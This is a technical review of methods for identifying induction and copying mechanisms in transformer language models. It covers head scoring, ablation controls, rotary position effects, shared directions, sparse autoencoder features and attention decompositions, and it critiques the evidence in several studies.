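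The choice of random tokens also matters. A model's vocabulary includes some tokens that rarely appeared in training, and a head may fail to copy one of these because the model never learned a useful vector for it. Feucht and colleagues avoid such tokens by shuffling the tokens of a real document. This creates a smaller problem, because real documents repeat common tokens such as "the". The current token can then have several earlier matches, which draw attention away from the intended one. Leaving out repeated tokens would prevent this.

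### Where a head attends and what it does

In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between attention and copying is 0.63 for tokens and 0.44 for concepts, so a head's attention score predicts its copying score only roughly. For a head whose attention score is two standard deviations above average, a straight-line fit predicts a copying score only 1.3 standard deviations above average for tokens and 0.9 for concepts. Many heads will be far from the fitted line.

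Attention reflects only the query-key half of a head. The output-value half may write little, or may lower the logit of the attended token, as it did in most of the top-scoring HAPAX heads.

The gap between induction scores and copying also appears when comparing whole models. Among the four base models that Bajaj and colleagues tested, Mistral 7B has the highest average induction score (0.54). But on the single-word copying test, it gives the right word a probability of 0.06%, the lowest of the four. It is more likely to repeat the current word. Instruction tuning lowers its average score slightly, to 0.50, but raises the probability of the right word to about 4%. The comparison is weak evidence about individual heads, because these averages are hard to reconcile with other studies and a few strong heads may matter more than the average.

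*Mechanistic Data Attribution* compared a score based on attention alone with one based on the whole head. Its method looks for the training examples that most strengthened an induction head, so it needs a measure of how well the head works. The main version uses what the head writes:

$$f = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} r_t^{(m)} \cdot u_{y_t}$$

Here *M* is the number of test sequences, $r_t^{(m)}$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position *t* of sequence *m*, and $y_t$ is the token it should copy. Multiplying $r_t^{(m)}$ by the vector $u_{y_t}$ gives the amount the head adds directly to that token's logit. The researchers also tried choosing training examples using only the prefix-matching score, which measures attention. Adding these examples to the training data strengthened induction less than adding those chosen by the original method. This is only indirect evidence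 about ranking heads, because the scores were used to choose training examples.

The same study also found a case where attention and effect agree. The researchers gave Pythia 14M three random tokens A B C, a gap, and then A B again. They measured how far the logit of C fell when they zero-ablated the main induction head. This drop grew during the same part of training as the head's prefix-matching score. Both measures also ranked the training runs in the same order, whether the researchers had added influential examples, removed them or left the data alone. But the test follows one known induction head in a model with 24 heads, so it doesn't show that two heads with equal attention scores have equal effects.

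A score can also miss heads that matter. In one of Xu's 51-million-parameter models, a screen for heads whose outputs vary with the prompt picked four in the last two layers. Removing them lowered accuracy at recalling the codeword from 0.526 to 0.273. Xu then removed four first-layer heads that the screen had picked only in a different training run, and accuracy fell slightly further, to 0.251. Xu concludes that this model uses both groups, but the only random control used heads from the last two layers, so some of the second drop may come from general damage to the first layer.

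Attention scores are therefore best for making a broad shortlist of heads to test. Xu found that a selectivity cutoff of 2 keeps every head that scores 10 or more and leaves 21% to 38% of all heads to test. An experimenter can then patch or remove each remaining head and measure the change in the correct token's logit.

### Heads with more than one role

Xu's screen measures six attention patterns, including attention to the first token, to the previous token and to the token that followed an earlier match. One way to summarise the results is to label each head by its strongest pattern. In large models that pattern is often attention to the first token, which many heads use as an attention sink. This label applies to 54% of heads in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B.

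These percentages can be high without most heads being idle, because the label requires a selectivity of only 30, or about a tenth of a head's attention. The rest can go to positions that matter for copying.

Head 14 of layer 11 in Pythia 410M (L11H14) has the label "first-token head", but removing it alone halves the model's copying accuracy. Its selectivity is 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. If Xu calculated these scores by dividing by the average attention to all the other positions, the head gives about 53% of its attention to the first token and 33% to B.

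Labels had a large effect on the number of induction heads counted in this model. When Xu labelled the 80 heads whose outputs varied most during training, only one was labelled an induction head. Scoring all 384 heads for induction, regardless of their strongest pattern, found 11 induction heads. Some of the other ten had a different label, and some may have ranked too low to be among the 80.

Removing L11H14 removes both of its roles, so the lost accuracy could come from either. An experimenter could block only the head's attention to B, as Crosbie and Shutova did for the whole induction pattern, and leave it free to attend to the first token. If accuracy still halved, the induction role would be the likely cause. Because the blocked attention shifts to other positions, the experimenter should also block a random position as a control.

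A head's label can depend on the position where it is measured. Xu repeated the labelling at five positions in the 124-million-parameter model. Of the 14 heads that attended mainly to the current token at the last position, 11 did so at all five, and seven of the nine previous-token heads also kept their label throughout. About a fifth of these labels therefore changed with position. Scoring every head for the pattern of interest at several positions avoids both problems.

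### Rotary embeddings and diffuse attention

Llama, Pythia, OLMo and Qwen models all encode position with rotary embeddings, which can make a head's match depend on how far back the matching token is. A rotary embedding divides each query and key vector into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the notation of *AdaRoPE* (2026), if pair *f* of a vector at position *i* holds the numbers *x* and *y*, the rotation turns them into *x*′ and *y*′:

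$$x' = x\cos(i\theta_f) - y\sin(i\theta_f), \qquad y' = y\cos(i\theta_f) + x\sin(i\theta_f), \qquad \theta_f = 10{,}000^{-2f/d}$$

where *d* is the length of the vector, *f* runs from 0 to *d*/2 − 1, and 10,000 is the usual constant. With $R_i$ for the rotation of the whole vector, the match between a query at position *i* and a key at position *j* is

$$(R_i q)^{\top}(R_j k) = q^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k$$

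Only the difference between the two positions remains. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) writes the same match as a sum of waves:

$$s(\Delta) = \sum_f \big[a_f \cos(\theta_f \Delta) + b_f \sin(\theta_f \Delta)\big]$$

Δ is the distance between the tokens, and $a_f$ and $b_f$ depend on the contents of the query and key. If *d* is 128, the fastest pair completes a full turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. A previous-token head can use the fast pairs to pick out a distance of exactly one. An induction head needs to match "w" with an earlier "w" at any distance, so the slow pairs are more useful.

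*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that Gemma-7B divides the frequencies in roughly this way, using fast pairs for position and slow pairs for meaning. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) argues against treating this as a fixed rule. Slow pairs still change the match with distance, only more gradually, and changing the length of the training texts can alter which frequencies a model uses. *LLM Biases* (2026) points out that the position rotary embeddings favour also depends on the contents of the query and key, so the match does not simply weaken with distance.

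This matters for the prefix-matching score because the usual test covers very few distances. When a sequence of *N* tokens appears twice, the token to copy is always *N* − 1 positions back. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 tokens, so the nearest match in their test is 24 positions back. *N* is between 8 and 20 in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* and 1,000 in the test by Bajaj and colleagues. For example, a pair with a frequency of 0.01 might add 1 to the match at a distance of zero. It would then add 0.97 at a distance of 24 but subtract 0.84 at 999. A head that relied on such pairs would score well on the short test and badly on the long one.

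Longer prompts also spread attention over more positions, even if the match doesn't change. The table shows how much attention B gets when every other position has a match score of 0.

| Match score of B | 100 other positions | 1,000 other positions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 92% | 52% |
| 5 | 60% | 13% |

With a cutoff of 0.3, the head counts as an induction head in three of these cases. Its score falls below the cutoff only when the match is weaker and the prompt is long, and a long-distance test could produce both conditions together.

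Xu's selectivity score corrects for prompt length only if it divides by the head's measured attention to the other positions. In the bottom row, this gives 148 for both prompts. The published formula divides by an even spread of attention instead, which gives 60 for the short prompt and 129 for the long one. Xu also estimated a separate noise floor for each model by measuring attention to random positions. By this standard, 25.8% of the heads in Pythia 1B have some induction pattern, compared with 4.7% in OLMo 1B.

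An attention sink lowers the raw score too, but value weighting can correct for it. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the first token, 25% to B and 15% to other positions, and the value vectors at those positions have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1 respectively. The raw score for B is 0.25, but the value-weighted score is 0.70. Value weighting doesn't help much when attention is spread thinly over many ordinary tokens.

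There is little direct evidence on how much rotary embeddings lower induction scores in trained models. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* reviews several studies of the induction circuit and says they all neglected rotary embeddings. Two papers on heads that retrieve distant information give some support, though neither measures a change in the induction score. *Full Attention Strikes Back* uses the slow pairs to approximate these heads' attention, and *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) suggests that such heads may use their dimensions inefficiently.

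A direct test would be simple because the rotation is known exactly. An experimenter could rotate B's key as if B were closer, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and recompute the head's attention. Any increase in attention to B would come from the change in distance rather than from the number of other tokens.

### Random heads as a control

In Xu's tests, removing random heads sometimes improved copying. For each head with an induction selectivity of at least 10, Xu removed a random head from the same layer. The table gives the model's accuracy (%) on the copying prompts for the original random set and eight more.

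| Model | Intact | Original set | Mean of eight others | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 36.05 | 8.02 | 0.65–28.30 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.75–1.95 |
| OLMoE | 4.80 | 6.55 | 6.73 | 3.85–15.60 |

Removing 11 random heads from Pythia 1B raised its correct answers from 81 to 721 out of 2,000. Xu removed the attention sinks and other suspect heads separately, but none reproduced the increase. Keeping the suspect heads and removing only the rest of the random set did not eliminate the increase. The cause is still unknown, but the result suggests that the intact model can copy much better than its accuracy indicates.

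Removing the 11 heads with an induction pattern lowered accuracy to zero. That is 36 percentage points lower than after removing the original random set, but less than one point lower than after removing the random set that left 0.65% accuracy. A researcher who drew only one random set could have reported either difference.

Xu recommends at least five random sets when a control has a large or unexpected effect. Five sets are enough to show that the control is unstable, but too few for a strong statistical claim. If the chosen heads were no different from random ones, they would still do more damage than all five random sets one time in six. Reducing that chance to 5% takes at least 19 sets.

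A control can also remove heads that take part in copying. When Xu removed OLMoE's four main induction heads, accuracy fell from 4.80% to zero, but removing four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.30%. The chosen heads had only 1.4 times the effect of the control. Xu attributes the control's effect to other heads in those layers with related roles. Excluding such heads would sharpen the contrast, but the control would no longer represent typical heads from those layers.

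Bajaj and colleagues draw random heads only from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores, but they don't match the random heads to the induction heads by layer. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the right word had a probability of about 0.065% with one head removed, 0.064% with 20 induction heads removed, and 0.97% with 20 random heads removed. The two groups differ by a factor of 15, even though removing the induction heads changed almost nothing. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the random heads normally work against copying. Reporting the intact model alongside both groups prevents readers from mistaking the difference for a drop caused by removing induction heads.

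Their list-copying scores also vary widely between prompts. Base Llama scored 0.08 lower after removing 25 random heads than after removing 25 induction heads. But the standard deviations are about 0.45 over 50 prompts, so each average has a standard error of about 0.06, and the difference could easily be chance. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the average score after removing 100 induction heads is 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Scores between 0 and 1 with that average can vary that much only if there are at most four of them. The score includes only cases where the model has just produced a letter from the list, so most of the 50 prompts probably gave no usable result.

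### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

The same heads can seem more or less important depending on the ablation method. Suppose an induction head raises a word's logit by ten times the attention it gives that word. In a list of 500 words, it gives 0.9 of its attention to B, so it adds 9 to B's logit.

| Intervention | What the head adds to the logits |
|---|---|
| None | 9 to B |
| Set the output to zero | Nothing |
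| Make the attention even | 0.02 to every word in the list |
| Average the output over unrelated texts | The same small amounts for any list |
| Use the output from another order of the list | 9 to a different word |

Resampling and zero ablation both lower B's logit by 9, but resampling lowers B's probability further because it also raises a competing word's logit. The choice of measure therefore matters as well as the choice of ablation.

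Bajaj and colleagues compared two of these interventions on the same heads. Their zero ablation sets all of a head's match scores to minus infinity. Softmax is undefined for such scores, so the software presumably replaces the attention weights with zeros. Their mean ablation replaces each match score with the average score, which spreads attention evenly. Both reduced the probability of the right word, but mean ablation reduced it less.

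They conclude that removing a head's influence completely has a stronger effect than only making its attention even. In the example above, 100 heads with even attention would add 2 to the logit of every word in the list, including B, which would favour the listed words over the rest of the vocabulary. This may explain part of the difference. Averaging the heads' outputs over unrelated texts, as Feucht and colleagues do, would not have this effect, so the two kinds of mean ablation are not interchangeable.

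Bajaj and colleagues didn't include resampling in the comparison. Xu used zero ablation and Feucht and colleagues used mean ablation, on different heads and tasks, so their results can't supply the missing comparison. Repeating Xu's random controls in Pythia 1B with mean ablation would be especially useful. If accuracy no longer rose to 36%, the original increase probably came from removing an output that those heads produce on every prompt.

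### An order of checks

A researcher who wants to claim that certain heads do the copying could proceed in this order:

1. Confirm that the intact model copies well enough for its score to fall, and record the logit of the right token as well as accuracy.
2. Score every head for the induction pattern, whatever its strongest pattern is, using several distances and prompt lengths. Test for copied meanings separately.
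3. Patch or remove each shortlisted head to find out whether it raises the right token's logit.
4. Remove the chosen heads together, on prompts that played no part in choosing them. Compare the result with the intact model and with at least 19 random sets from the same layers, and report the full range.
5. Repeat the removal with a second type of ablation.
6. Test the model on random tokens, translation and ordinary text, to distinguish a loss of token copying from a loss of meaning or general damage.
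7. Patch the heads' outputs into a prompt with nothing to copy, to find out whether they are enough to restore the right token.

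## Looking for copying in subspaces and features

These checks all start from a list of heads, but the head may be the wrong unit. A single head can have several unrelated functions, and it can share a function with other heads.

There is good evidence that some heads have several functions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have multiple unrelated roles. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a clear example in an early head of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. The head attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from each line break to an earlier one. As with the two-role head in Pythia 410M, removing it would disturb all its behaviours.

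Attention superposition is the spreading of one function across several heads. It is hard to establish, because heads with the same function may be duplicates. Instead of analyzing individual heads, researchers have looked for directions in the residual stream that many heads share, or trained a second model that divides attention into smaller units.

### The coupling coefficient

Wang's coupling coefficient *C*, which served earlier to group heads into communities, scores how well what one component writes lines up with what a later one reads. Its square is a weighted average over pairs of directions:

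$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its *k*-th input direction, $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's squared weight on its *ℓ*-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two directions. If a writer uses only one direction, and a reader splits its squared weight equally between that direction and another at right angles to it, then $C^2$ is 0.5 and *C* is about 0.71.

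When either component's directions are rotated at random, $C^2$ averages exactly 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, so the chance level of *C* is about 0.036. In the seven models Wang mapped, 70% to 89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance. Many of these were below chance, which means the later head reads little from the directions the earlier one writes to. In untrained models, only 2% to 3% of pairs were that far from chance.

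The coefficient depends only on the weights, so it shows which components could communicate but not whether they do on a given prompt, which ablation can test. Wang ranked the MLP neurons of GPT-2 small by their coupling to its five strongest induction heads, then mean-ablated the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons. This removed 19.5% of the copying gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Ablating only the top 100 removed less than 1%, so the contribution is spread over hundreds of neurons.

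### Deleting two directions

Wang next looked for directions that matter to the whole model. The coupling between a single direction *v* and a matrix *X* is $\lVert X^\top v \rVert^2 / \lVert X \rVert_F^2$. Wang added this up over the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, along with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. The directions with the largest totals are the leading eigenvectors of

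$$S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

From the top ten, Wang chose the two directions that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. Induction depends on position, and deleting directions that carry a lot of content would harm every kind of prediction. In Pythia 160M, deleting the two directions with the largest totals removed 46% of the copying gain, while deleting the two Wang chose removed 95.8%.

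The GPT-2 models have a matrix of learned position vectors, so Wang could choose the directions from the weights alone. The Pythia models use rotary embeddings and have no such matrix, so Wang ran 32 random sequences through each model and averaged the middle-layer residual stream at each position. The choice of directions for Pythia therefore also depends on activations.

To delete the two directions, Wang made them perpendicular columns of unit length in a matrix *V* and replaced the residual stream *x* with

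$$x - VV^\top x$$

at the input of every layer and again before the model computes its logits. The table shows how much of the copying gain this destroyed, with the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats, in brackets. The other rows give the results of deleting the two directions in which activations vary most, the two coordinates with the largest activations, the two main directions of the position vectors, and two random directions.

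| Directions deleted | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | Pythia 160M | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's directions | 92.3% (+1.6) | 82.5% (+3.4) | 81.8% (+1.3) | 95.8% (+8.1) | 85.9% (+9.7) | 89.5% (+8.6) |
| Most variation | 87.4% (+7.0) | 88.5% (+7.7) | 86.6% (+3.4) | 42.0% (+3.8) | 78.0% (+7.2) | 84.5% (+8.2) |
| Largest coordinates | 57.5% (+4.2) | 71.2% (+5.1) | −19.0% (+1.8) | 35.4% (+2.4) | 83.5% (+6.9) | 36.5% (+8.4) |
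| Main position directions | 31.3% (+0.4) | 2.3% (+0.1) | 2.0% (+0.0) | 32.1% (+4.2) | 87.9% (+6.5) | 68.1% (+9.3) |
| Random | 0.2% (+0.1) | 1.3% (+0.1) | 0.1% (+0.0) | 3.0% (+0.2) | 0.2% (+0.0) | 0.2% (+0.0) |

Wang left out GPT-Neo 125M because deleting two random directions already destroyed 60% to 98% of its copying gain.

The result is most convincing in GPT-2 small and large. In GPT-2 small, the deletion raised the loss on the repeated tokens from 0.25 to 11.89 nats but barely changed the loss on their first appearance (12.56 to 12.84). But the deletion also hurt predictions on ordinary text, where a loss increase of 1.6 nats cuts the typical probability of the right token to a fifth of what it was.

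The deletion nearly destroyed the Pythia models' ability to predict text. Guessing at random among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, and the deletion added between 8.1 and 9.7 nats to the models' original loss. We would expect models this badly damaged to stop copying too.

The random directions are a weak control, because two arbitrary directions out of hundreds or thousands carry very little of what the model uses. A better comparison is with deletions that harm the prediction of ordinary text by a similar amount. In Pythia 6.9B, deleting the two largest coordinates did about as much of this harm as deleting Wang's directions but destroyed much less of the copying gain, so general damage doesn't explain all of the lost copying. But deleting the directions with the most variation had almost the same effect as deleting Wang's, on both ordinary text and copying. In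 Pythia 2.8B, deleting the main position directions destroyed slightly more copying than deleting Wang's and did less harm to ordinary text.

### Where copying is computed and what it needs

Even a clean result would not show that the model computes copying in these two directions. Wang deleted them at every layer, which affects every component that uses them, including those that only prepare information for the induction heads. Two numbers are also hardly enough to specify which of 50,000 tokens to copy, and Wang chose these directions because they carry relatively little information about tokens.

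In GPT-2, the directions more likely carry position information that the previous-token heads use to find the preceding token. If so, deleting the directions would stop these heads from finding it reliably, and the induction heads would have no marks to match. Measuring the previous-token heads' attention after the deletion would test this.

This explanation works less well for Pythia, because its rotary embeddings already give the heads relative positions. All of Wang's sequences began with the same special token, so the estimated position directions may partly separate the first position from the rest. The first position is often an attention sink, and deleting the directions that identify it could disrupt attention throughout the model. Repeating the estimate without that position would test this.

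Two other experiments could narrow down where copying happens. One is to delete the directions only from the induction heads' inputs. The other is to patch the two coordinates from a prompt with a repeated sequence into a prompt with nothing to copy. If the right token's probability didn't rise, the directions would be necessary for copying but not sufficient.

### Splitting a layer's output into features

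A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few items in a large dictionary of directions, called features. Kissane and colleagues trained one on the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 small, and on one layer each of Gemma-2B and a two-layer model. For each token, they join the weighted sums of value vectors from all the heads in a layer into one long vector *z*, before $W_O$ mixes them. The autoencoder then approximates it as

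$$z = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $f_i$ is how active the feature is (usually zero), *b* is a constant, and ε is the part the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. Each stretch of $d_i$ belongs to one head, so its norm indicates how much that head contributes to the feature.

In the two-layer model, one feature is active when "board" should come next by induction. If "blackboard" occurs early in a text, the feature becomes active at the next "black". Kissane and colleagues checked this feature on a million tokens and found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the feature stayed inactive. In those places "board" was not a sensible prediction, often because another token was a better candidate for copying. They found hundreds of similar features, each for a different token.

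The features also helped explain why GPT-2 small has so many induction heads that look redundant. Some mainly copy after a long match with earlier text, while others generally copy after a short one. Random repeated sequences contain both kinds of match, so a prefix-matching score could rank both kinds of head highly.

To measure reconstruction error, Kissane and colleagues put the rebuilt output back into the model and compared the loss with that from zeroing the whole layer:

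$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rebuilt}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.5 with the layer zeroed and 3.1 with the rebuilt output, the autoencoder has recovered 80% of the lost performance. Recovery ranged from 75% in Gemma-2B to 99% in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and the other layers of GPT-2 small ranged from 76% to 90%. These are averages over ordinary text, so an autoencoder could score well and still fail completely to rebuild some kinds of copying. A better test for induction would measure how well the model copies random tokens with the rebuilt output in place.

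### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

An autoencoder trained on a layer's output can show what the heads copied but not why they attended to it. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, instead train a replacement for the whole attention layer. The replacement receives the layer's input and learns to predict its output, using thousands of small heads that each write in only one direction. A small head's activity at position *i* is

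$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is its attention weight and $w_v$ is the single direction it reads at each position. Only the most active heads write anything. In Pythia 160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 in each layer, and 64 are active for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace 32, and 128 are active.

One small head in Pythia 160M copies only "you". Its query encodes the current token, such as "thank", and best matches the key at a "you" that followed the same token earlier. This is the ordinary induction rule, limited to one word. Other small heads copy last names, abbreviations or Italian text.

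He and colleagues then traced each small head back to the original heads. About half came mainly from a single original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. The "you" head came almost equally from heads 0 and 7 of layer 5. Elsewhere they say that only about 25% of the small heads are spread over several originals, which doesn't match this breakdown.

The replacement left 11.3% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained. When He and colleagues fixed the queries and keys to those of the original heads, the figure rose to 12.4%, so the replacement does more than divide up existing attention patterns. But groups of 64 or 128 small heads still share their queries and keys, so the small heads aren't fully independent. Early attempts to find small heads that feed the queries or keys of others, as previous-token heads feed induction heads, failed. The method therefore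 recovers induction heads better than their connection to previous-token heads.

### Does one function really lie across several heads?

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report further evidence of spreading across heads, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. They trained features that can each combine the attention patterns of several heads in an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often used the same mix of heads.

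Luger and colleagues are more cautious. They suspect that attention superposition exists but know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. They would want to see a behaviour that is hard to recognise in any single head but clear when several are viewed together.

Duplication may explain much of this disagreement. Suppose two heads both attend to the earlier "you" and copy it. A method designed to use few features will represent both heads with one feature, which is then spread over the two heads even though each could copy "you" by itself. To distinguish duplication from copying that requires both heads, one could keep only one of them and check whether it still copies "you" under the same conditions.

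Each feature writes in a single direction, but an ordinary induction head can copy thousands of different tokens. Luger and colleagues note that these methods split such a head across many features, when it might be better understood as one behaviour. The hundreds of features like the one for "board" may therefore reflect the autoencoder's design more than the model's.

### Why a head attends to a particular token

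Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, keep the original heads but divide their attention scores among pairs of features. They first use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. A head's score before softmax is a product of what it reads at the two positions, so it splits into one term for each pair:

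$$s_{i,j} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. If a feature for "Mary" at the current position and a feature for "token after Mary" at an earlier position together contribute 4 to an attention score of 6, the match on "Mary" accounts for two-thirds of the score.

They applied this to a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" forward attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads mark "Sally" as following "Aunt", partly by matching first names with the titles before them. Both sets of heads therefore use meaning as well as exact tokens and positions.

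Kamath and colleagues then removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted other common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suggest that later heads had been compensating for the removal.

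Luger and colleagues used the same method to examine fuzzy induction in a poem. At "gleam", one head attends to the line break after "dream". It matches a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after that sound, then simply copies the line break. This is soft matching, in the terms used earlier. The example supports the idea that the ordinary two-step circuit can produce fuzzy induction if its vectors contain the right information.

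The method explains the score at one position, but attention also depends on the competing scores at other positions. The error terms are also a problem, and in a multiple-choice example they hid where the model got the information that marked the right answer. The aunt and poem cases are individual prompts, so they show that this kind of matching occurs but not how common it is.

### How induction builds up across layers

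In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) looked for the layers at which induction appears, without dividing the model into heads or features. He repeated sequences of 64 random tokens, shortened one token's vector at the model's input by 5%, and measured how much the residual stream changed at every other position after each attention layer and MLP.

Suppose the first two tokens are A and B. The second A comes 63 places after the first B, and the second B comes 64 places after it. If the model is using the first B to predict what follows the second A, changing the first B should have a strong effect 63 places later. But in the early layers, the largest change was usually 64 places later, which only links the two copies of B.

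In Gemma-2-2B, the peak moved from 64 to 63 places mostly between layers 15 and 20 of 26. In GPT-2 XL, it moved smoothly between about layers 15 and 30 of 48. In Llama-3.2-3B, it moved back and forth in the early layers before settling at 63. The change at 63 places also grew gradually in Gemma, with jumps after the attention in layers 6 and 22 and after the MLPs in the last two layers. Attention and MLPs contributed about equally overall.

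Such a small change is less likely than an ablation to push the model outside its normal range. The pattern in Gemma also kept the same shape when Luick varied the size of the change from 0.5% to 30%. But the method measures the size of a response, not whether it makes the right token more likely. A large response after an MLP may only amplify what an earlier head copied. The tests used only random tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters or fewer.

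Luger and colleagues later found that early induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku often copy exact matches, while those in the middle layers perform fuzzier induction. Luick couldn't have seen this difference using random tokens. Jermyn and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on the value vectors of the two layers with the clearest induction heads. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error, which suggests that the layers carry overlapping information. The gradual build-up may therefore come partly from several layers copying the same token. Repeating Luick's measurement after removing the earlier induction heads would help test this.

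### What each unit costs

Computing Wang's map for Pythia 6.9B takes only 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Learned units require much more computing resources. The replacement for each attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 512 million parameters, compared with 64 million in the original. The replacements for all 32 layers have about 16 billion parameters, twice as many as the whole original model.

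| Unit | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Head or group of heads | Whether copying depends on these parts of the model | A head's functions are removed together |
| Shared directions | Whether copying needs information carried there | Deletion affects many components and can badly damage ordinary prediction |
| Features of a layer's output | What is copied, and which heads contribute | No explanation of attention; 1% to 25% of the loss not recovered |
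| Small replacement heads | What is copied, from where, and what was matched | About 11% of the variation unexplained; shared queries and keys |
| Pairs of features | Why a head gave a position a high score | Error terms, and inspection of individual prompts |
| Response after each layer | Where sensitivity to the earlier token grows | No link to particular heads |

Heads have an advantage for testing whether a model depends on a component, because they are parts of the model itself and have no reconstruction error. Features are better for finding out what a head matches and copies. The intervention on "Aunt Sally" combines the two by changing one feature only where selected heads read it. Repeating this intervention on many prompts, with unrelated features of similar strength as a control, would show how often the model relies on that kind of match.
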